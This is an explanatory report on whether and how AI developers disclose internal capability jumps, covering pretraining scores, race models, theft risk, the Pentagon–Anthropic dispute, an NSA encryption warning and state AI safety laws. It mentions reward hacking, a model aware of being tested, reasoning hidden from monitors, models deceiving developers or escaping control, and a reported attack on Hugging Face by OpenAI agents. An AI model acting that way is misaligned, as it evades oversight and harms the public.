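Microsoft was the first to respond with a score of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test sample, which Microsoft used with permission. The two companies' models use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman said the model was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

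Microsoft could also estimate how far behind it was. 机器之心 gives a score of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At the recent rate of improvement, Microsoft's 0.058 gap to Astra equals about four and a half months of progress, and its gap to OpenAI's unreleased model equals nearly seven. These figures cover only pretraining. Suleyman warned that Microsoft's access to the test sample was a special case, and he expected other companies to need common test sets and a score per byte.

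Thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to publish their scores, even if outsiders couldn't compare them at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR also hoped that others would follow. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Google hadn't published a series of its own by 5 December, when commentators were again asking it to.

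On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's scores back to Claude 1 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's quiet period ran until 14 December, so securities law had not blocked the disclosure. Anthropic measures its scores on its own data and in its own units, so a rival can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

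The curve still gave competitors new information. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all scored 0.279, but scores fell quickly in 2026, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. 机器之心 reported three unreleased models dated August, September and November, at 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. So in August Anthropic had a model that almost matched the pretraining score of Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

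A rival can get a similar estimate of the gap from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures finished models. The November internal model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. If scores rise 29 points a year, the rate dprkay used for the recent trend, a competitor that had just caught up with Fable 5.2 would learn from these figures that it was still about three months behind.

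### Why Anthropic rejected a limit on pretraining alone

Kaplan praised Pachocki's disclosure and agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw three drawbacks in using pretraining scores as a limit.

Pretraining scores don't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining score of 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) pretraining score, 0.876, but scored only 137 on the index. A limit of 0.89 on the pretraining score would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

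A developer could also make its pretraining score look worse without hurting its product, by changing how it adjusts the model near the end of pretraining or by testing it on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a good pretraining score, so the developer would lose almost nothing. To make a model look worse on the capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, which auditors could detect more easily. At present, a developer that publishes its pretraining scores wants them to look low, but under a limit, a developer close to the line would want them to look high.

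Finally, a limit could push developers toward smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considered this more dangerous, because a model trained on a flawed reward learns to pursue the reward instead of the intended goal. He cited an automated test for misconduct, in which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. He called the evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that Anthropic was testing it. He also accepted one of OpenAI's concerns, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors would see it.

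He proposed instead combining the capability index with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial interests here. Anthropic's proposal would have independent evaluators measure finished models, while OpenAI's would restrict the stage at which the company had just shown rapid gains.

### Models of a race

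*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. In this model, danger tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

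Suppose two labs care only about winning. Each lab's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and its safety level can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If capabilities are public, the weaker lab has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The leader then stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 42 percent.

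If each lab knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half that capability, and the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If neither lab knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero, because a lab that cut its safety slightly would lose at least as much from the added risk as it gained from better odds of winning.

Real labs already know how good their own models are, so disclosure tells them how good their rivals' models are. In these examples that makes a disaster more likely, but a milder rivalry reverses the result. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1 and the loser still gets half the prize if the winner's AI is safe. The chance of disaster is then 56 percent if each lab knows only its own capability and 42 percent if capabilities are public, because a lab that can see it is losing would rather let a rival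 win safely than take big risks to win.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought two of the 2016 assumptions were unrealistic, because the stronger team doesn't always win and the loser's behaviour can also cause a disaster. They pointed out that Soviet scientists discovered that graphite could slow neutrons before Enrico Fermi used it in the American programme, but failed to apply the finding.

In their model, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much capability determines who wins. In one common formula, where r is decisiveness, labs with capabilities of 6 and 4 have winning chances in the ratio 6ʳ to 4ʳ. The stronger lab's chance is 50 percent if r is 0, 60 percent if r is 1, and 98 percent if r is 10. When luck mostly decides the race, cutting corners on safety gains a lab very little, so it doesn't cut them, whatever it knows about capabilities. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first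 most dangerous when capabilities are private, and it becomes most dangerous when they are public only once decisiveness is very high.

A second parameter lets the losing lab's precautions affect the total risk. Weaker labs then take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each lab also bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, and this effect outweighs the first, so overall risk rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that sharing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and cautioned against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

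*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes a third model, in which two labs each receive private evidence of a coming danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

| | Racing to the precipice | Emery-Xu and colleagues | *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* |
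|---|---|---|---|
| What a lab may know | Nothing, its own capability, or everyone's | The same three cases | Its own warning, and whatever the other lab shows it |
| Who wins | The highest score, for certain | Partly a matter of luck | Labs fear losing their position |
| Source of danger | The winner's low safety level | Low safety at either lab | Labs fail to act on warnings |
| Effect of sharing | Often raises risk | Raises risk most in highly decisive races | Helps only if the rival believes it |

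It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, meaning how predictably investment leads to progress. Kaplan wrote that pretraining scores can forecast how strong a model will be, which suggests that progress is fairly predictable from investment. But Eliezer Yudkowsky observed of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Emery-Xu and colleagues recommended openness for the early stage, and AI research in 2026 is probably more decisive than that, so their result gives only limited support for publishing scores now.

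### When a warning looks like a trick

In the ICML model, labs set the threshold for acting on danger too high because they could lose their place in the race by acting, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. A lab can make this worse by choosing evidence that exaggerates the danger, because its rival learns to distrust whatever the lab shares.

A lab has a reason to exaggerate danger if a warning would slow its competitor. For example, a rival might think there is a 20 percent chance of real danger and be willing to pause only if the chance is at least 40 percent. If it expects a lab with real evidence always to warn, and a lab without evidence to warn half the time, a warning raises its estimate only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent, and it does not pause. It would pause if it thought the chance that a lab without evidence would warn was below 37.5 percent.

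In the model, a disclosure is more believable when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Microsoft could do this with OpenAI's scores, because it had the test sample and could run it on its own model. Anthropic's rivals can't check Anthropic's curve this way. The more they could check, the more they would learn about their own position, so the most believable disclosures are often the most useful to competitors.

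Anthropic's announcement of 30 November drew the kind of suspicion found in the model. Amodei said the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and he wanted Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objected that no outsider had seen the original schedule or could check when training began. In its 26 October filing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so the announcement presented part of an earlier risk warning as a safety measure.

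That filing makes the delay easier to believe, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches pointed out that the products Anthropic needed this quarter had arrived on schedule. OpenAI took the subject seriously, at least in public. Within hours, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

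### Whether announcements make rivals race harder

In a 2025 essay against secret AI development, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he used to expect announcements of major milestones to make rivals race harder, but had come to think they would be racing about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't, as the Soviet Union had learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress knew nothing.

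His argument is strongest about effort. A company that already spends all the money it can raise and employs all the researchers it can hire can't increase its effort much. But news of a competitor's jump could help it raise more money, since its investors read the same announcement. The news could also help it choose better research directions. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that the openness he wanted would point competitors toward the right research and let them distill stronger models. They also noted that American companies probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the United States.

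Others replied that a rule applying to every company would have different effects from one company's decision. Insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, so disclosure would mostly inform people outside the industry. This reply is more convincing about a model's existence and strength than about the method behind it, because knowing that a rival is three months ahead doesn't tell a company which experiments to run.

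The events after 22 November are a small test of whether disclosure makes competitors speed up. Microsoft published a score and Anthropic published its curve, but neither cited OpenAI's news as a reason to speed up. Anthropic had decided on a delay before OpenAI published anything. But companies rarely announce that they are speeding up, and two weeks is too short for a change in spending or training plans to become visible.

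## Theft, national security and government control

News of a capability jump may lead foreign spies to try to steal the model, or the developer's own government to try to control it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists both among the reasons a developer might hide very fast progress. A developer that fears theft can still brief its own government in confidence, but one that fears government control has to hide the jump from officials too.

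### What a thief needs to know

A thief could take a model's weights or the methods behind it. Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone with enough chips to run them, while stolen methods take longer to use but help with every later model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over two hours.

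To steal a model, a thief has to know which company has it, where the company keeps the weights, and which people or machines can access them. Announcing a capability jump usually reveals only which company has the model, but it also suggests that the model is worth the expense of stealing.

Suppose an intelligence service could attempt a theft for $50 million with a one in ten chance of success. The attempt is worthwhile only if the service values the model at more than $500 million. It values an ordinary new model at $300 million and one that represents a large jump at $2 billion, so news of a jump would make the attempt worthwhile. But the service may suspect a jump without any news. If it thinks the chance of a hidden jump is p, the model's expected value in millions of dollars is 2,000p + 300(1 − p). This exceeds 500 when p is above about 12 percent, and the service then attacks even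 if the developer has announced nothing.

Most large intelligence services probably suspect the leading AI developers at least that strongly, since everyone knows who the leaders are and that they have unreleased models. Hiding a jump should therefore protect a developer less against states than against criminals, who choose among thousands of companies. Hiding the method is more useful than hiding the jump, because a spy who knows the name of a technique knows which files to look for.

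### How well developers guard their models

In a 2024 report on securing AI model weights, the research institute RAND described 38 ways to steal them and five levels of defence. It concluded that developers could not yet reach the top level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, and would probably need help from national security agencies to get there.

Anthropic made a similarly limited claim in 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It said the new measures should stop most attackers, but not states that singled out the company. In November 2026, it delayed its next training run partly to improve security, so it evidently still saw gaps.

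Thieves have already obtained some AI developers' secrets. In 2023 an intruder read messages on an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. Executives told employees and the board, but the public learned of the theft more than a year later from the New York Times. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Because Ding worked at Google, he didn't need a public announcement to know what was valuable.

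These cases suggest that silence about capabilities is a poor substitute for security. They also show that silence puts other people at risk, because if a state steals a model that nobody outside the company knew about, the potential victims of its cyberattacks have had no chance to prepare.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

The historical record mostly supports Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that the Manhattan Project was better hidden from Congress than from Soviet spies. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, yet only a few congressional leaders knew its purpose. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed them in 1944 so that they would approve the money without a debate. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, had dropped his questions about the project at Stimson's request, and he received a full briefing only after he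 became president in April 1945.

Soviet intelligence was well informed about the American atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and his younger colleague Theodore Hall also passed on secrets. When Truman hinted to Stalin in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise.

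In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing its research or reporting its scores might attract attention in the same way.

Wartime secrecy did work against some foreign governments. Germany and Japan learned little about the Allied atomic bomb project. Britain hid its codebreaking from the Germans and, until the 1970s, from its own public, but a Soviet agent on the codebreaking staff gave Moscow some of the results. Both secrets reached the Soviet Union, which had recruited insiders in each project. AI companies employ thousands of civilians without wartime censorship or military guards, so they would probably find it harder to keep out a determined spy.

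A stolen model would also be useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, because it still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. With stolen AI weights, the slow and expensive work of training is already done. Theft is therefore a more serious problem for AI than the Manhattan Project comparison implies. This is a reason for strong security, but not for withholding information from elected officials.

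### What a government can do to a developer

A government can use its powers over a new model only if officials know the model exists. The table lists the main such powers in the United States.

| Tool | What the government can do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory contracts | Put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers, under the Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with this law in February |
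| Classification | Restrict information that the government owns or controls | It has no general power to classify a company's private research |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send technology abroad | The Biden administration wrote a rule for model weights; the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| Procurement ban | Exclude a supplier from government contracts | In force against Anthropic for Pentagon contracts |
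| State-led project | Build models itself or take over a developer | None |

Classification applies mainly to the government's own information, so a developer that takes on secret government work may lose the right to disclose part of what it knows. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a developer could not lawfully publish a bomb design that its model generated. The government can also order an inventor who applies for a patent to keep the invention secret.

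Export controls can restrict a developer's research staff as well as its sales, because the United States treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. The abandoned rule covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below that limit, so a rule written that way would have missed them. Officials would need developers' internal figures to write a better rule, so a developer that dislikes controls has a reason not to volunteer them.

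A complete government takeover of an AI developer would be legally difficult. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. But a government could get much of the same control through contracts and regulation. Stix and colleagues allow for companies merging with future government projects or undergoing "soft" nationalisation, and argue that the main risks of internal deployment would remain even then.

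### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits and publicly criticised the government. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

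Anthropic challenged the two orders in different courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explained that under her ruling the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but could not punish the company by telling contractors to avoid unrelated business with it.

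On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other order by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might commit it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore decided that the Pentagon didn't have to show bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic has challenged the decision, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk unless the company wins.

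The appeals court linked the order to a contract term that Anthropic had refused, not to its public statements or the strength of its models. The case is therefore weak evidence that announcing a capability jump gets a developer into trouble. Anthropic still announced Mythos Preview five weeks after Hegseth's order, though only after a leak.

The ruling may still discourage some disclosures. The evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon argued that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Developers' system cards often describe cases in which a model refused a task or behaved unexpectedly. The ruling gives developers that sell to the military a reason to leave such cases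 out, even though they are among the facts safety researchers most want.

Other companies could face similar orders. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted that the court's reading could let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A more capable model would raise the stakes in such a dispute, because officials would want it more and be more bothered by a refusal.

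### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has taken a lighter approach than the Pentagon. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that he called "morally binding". According to Aktuálně.cz's *Experti varují před AI, Trump brzdit nechce*, the companies promised to build internal controls that track what their AI can do, hire outside auditors, and set up independent committees to oversee this work. Officials met the signers again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and would aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027.

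None of the commitments in those reports requires a company to tell the public about an internal capability jump. An auditor would see more than the public, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Under its charter, it must also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

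The task force is not a state-led AI project, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* noted that it won't operate as a research laboratory. By mid-October it was telling developers to report incidents, and Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That warning applies when something has gone wrong, and a model that improves sharply without causing harm isn't obviously an incident.

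Clayton has said little to suggest that he would stop a developer for moving too fast. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." A developer that fears a forced slowdown therefore has less reason to hide a jump from this administration than from a more cautious one. But officials who want America to be first may also want to decide who can use the leading model, and the task force puts an intelligence chief and a senior Pentagon official in charge of the subject.

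### Why a developer might tell the government

A developer can gain a lot by telling officials about a capability jump. The government buys AI, and it can help with security that companies can't manage alone. Stix and colleagues suggested a trade in which companies share information about their internal systems and the government gives them better security and access to energy. A developer may also want rules that slow its competitors. Dario Amodei wants a waiting period for every leading developer, and Congress is more likely to impose one if it sees evidence of what the new models can do.

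Suppose a developer would gain $10 billion if the government responded to news of a capability jump with contracts and protection, and lose $30 billion if it responded by taking control. If officials had no other way to find out, disclosure would pay only if the chance of a friendly response was more than 75 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that officials will find out anyway and, feeling deceived, take control. Staying silent then costs $15 billion on average, so disclosure pays if the chance of a friendly response is more than 37.5 percent.

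Confidential briefings make this choice easier because rivals and the public don't hear about the jump. Regulation FD also allows listed developers to give such briefings. According to the forum post on secret intelligence explosions, even the government probably wouldn't be fully informed if AI became a national security project, and some important decision-makers would likely be left out.

### Confidential testing by government institutes

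Two government bodies specialise in testing advanced AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science ministry. Developers give them access voluntarily, often before a model's release. The testers try the model on tasks such as finding software flaws, tell the developer what they found, and may later publish some of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024.

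For example, in 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take over the agent in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The public learned of the flaws in September, about two months after the product went on sale. They had already been fixed, so disclosure did the company little harm.

If a developer shows CAISI an unreleased model that it intends to keep for its own research, the usual process doesn't lead to a public report. A journalist could request the test results under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law exempts confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly, to cover information that a company normally keeps private and gives to the government on a promise of privacy.

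The institutes also depend on the developers' goodwill, since a developer that disliked what a tester published could refuse access to its next model. An American developer has a further reason to be careful with CAISI, which is part of the same government as the Pentagon. The British institute has no power over the developer's American contracts, so it may be an easier place to start.

Confidential testing can still help the public, because officials may act on what they learn. For example, they could warn hospitals and banks to fix flaws in their software without naming the model that found them.

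### The encryption discoveries

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, told operators of sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official refused to name the companies and said the discovery was different from the theoretical results Anthropic had published that week.

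The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption now in use (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

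| Question | What the public had learned by 4 December |
|---|---|
| Is there a discovery? | Yes, with confirmation from American and British officials |
| Who made it? | AI companies that officials did not name |
| Which encryption does it weaken? | "Some" systems in current use |
| How strong is the model behind it? | Nothing |
| What should people do? | Move to the newer encryption standards |

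The last answer is the most useful to people who run networks, and officials gave it without publishing the attack. But the warning was nearly useless for judging how quickly AI is improving, because officials didn't identify the model or explain how much of the work it had done. The vagueness also encouraged exaggeration, as in the headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, which went further than anything officials had confirmed.

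The warning may also have helped attackers a little, as missing physics papers helped Flyorov. Attackers now know that a weakness exists, and the NSA's guidance names encryption methods that operators should remove, though the NSA already had reasons to distrust some of them.

Telling the government apparently had a downside for the companies. The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before it issued the public warning. The agency wanted a small, separate team to do any further work in close coordination with it, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly already sealed off its cryptography work from the rest of the company. The NSA had also spent months using AI to examine encryption standards and kept the results secret.

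The reports describe a request, not an order, and neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied it. The public knows about it only because people familiar with the matter talked to reporters.

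## Reporting duties under AI safety laws

AI companies told the American government about the encryption weaknesses in private, and officials decided what the public would hear. Some private reports have been compulsory since January 2026, when California began requiring large AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the dangers of using their models internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027, and the European Union's AI Act regulates the same companies.

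Suppose that on 10 March 2027 a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue finds that an unreleased model has doubled the speed of the developer's research. Only the developer's staff use the model, the developer has no plan to sell access, and nothing has gone wrong. None of the four laws would require the developer to tell the public. They might require it to tell a government office, depending on how much computing power went into the model, where staff use it and how the developer assesses its own risks.

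### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", defined as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, so a developer could let an outside reviewer test its model without publishing a report. If it sold access to even a few business partners, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

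For a model that stays inside the company, SB 53 instead requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. If the developer sent its last summary on 28 February, the next would be due around 28 May, 11 weeks after it measured the doubling. By then it would have made as much progress as it ordinarily would in about five months.

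The summary might not mention the doubling, because the duty concerns catastrophic risk and a faster research programme isn't a catastrophic risk in itself. The law defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of these things:

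- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Faster research could raise the last of these risks, for instance if staff no longer had time to review the model's code, but the developer judges whether it has done so.

A developer can't avoid the duty by never assessing the risk. SB 53 requires it to publish and comply with a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a critical point, and a developer that wrote the same threshold into its SB 53 framework would have to act on it in March.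 A vaguer framework creates fewer duties, so the law gives developers some reason to write one.

The compute threshold could exempt the model. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fell below the threshold. SB 53 also counts compute used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. If Anthropic's figure included that compute, most of those models were not frontier models under the law, and the company did not have to send California a summary of the risks from using them. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

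A developer that fails to send a required summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. At 4 percent interest, Anthropic would earn $1 million on its cash and short-term investments in less than two hours.

### What happens to the summary

The California Legislature exempted the internal-use summaries from public records requests and told the emergency office to show them only to staff with a specific need to know. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the law doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may pass on. The law also gives the office no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary.

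Late amendments to California's SB 53 removed the internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed.

The public will learn little about the summaries, even in aggregate. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but this report doesn't have to cover internal use. Developers file both kinds of report through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, which gives no count of filings.

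### Why a jump isn't an incident

SB 53 sets short deadlines for "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days to tell the emergency office about one, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four cases:

- Someone steals or alters a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
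- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53, California's first AI safety law, does not cover a doubling of research speed. It also did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake.

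On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleged that the company had created a public nuisance and broken a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims concern how OpenAI tested its models. They give developers a reason to be careful with dangerous models. They may also give developers a reason to write less about the dangers they foresee, since Bonta's office argued that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

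OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack but would not cover the March model, which has not attacked anyone.

### New York and Illinois

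New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains its final wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, bringing the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as modelled substantially on the New York and California laws.

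| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| How often | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Regularly |
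| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A developer that trained its model in Texas would owe New York a summary if researchers in a Manhattan office used the model, but not if only staff in San Francisco used it.

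In New York, a developer can report less often than every three months, such as once a year, only if the state's office agrees. The office may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. New York officials therefore have clearer authority than California's to alert others to a worrying summary.

Large developers must also file a statement naming the company, its main owners and its contacts, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies companies for the state to watch but doesn't list their models.

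Under the act, New York's financial regulator may later consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. This power might allow a rule requiring developers to report a large rise in research speed, though a developer would probably argue that the act is about catastrophic risk.

Illinois requires similar summaries, which Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes as regular reports on developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state will set up a confidential channel for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. However, Illinois might not receive anything useful about a capability jump in March 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to have a framework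 and an audit begin only on 1 January 2028, and the framework is where a developer commits itself to assessing internal risks.

Illinois's audit requirement could eventually matter more than developers' summaries. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists annual independent audits among the law's requirements, along with frameworks that cover internal use. Neither California nor New York requires an audit. If a developer's framework promised a review before wide internal use and an auditor found that no review had taken place, the auditor could report it without relying on the developer's summary.

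### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the Act could cover models that the three states' laws don't. But the Act regulates general-purpose models once a developer places them on the EU market, and the March model isn't for sale.

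In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) concluded that the EU AI Act would cover most general-purpose models in internal operational use. The Act applies to AI systems, meaning working applications built on models, as well as to models themselves, and a company can put a system into service for its own use. According to Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Staff who use a model for research usually connect it to the company's code and computers, which makes it part of a system.

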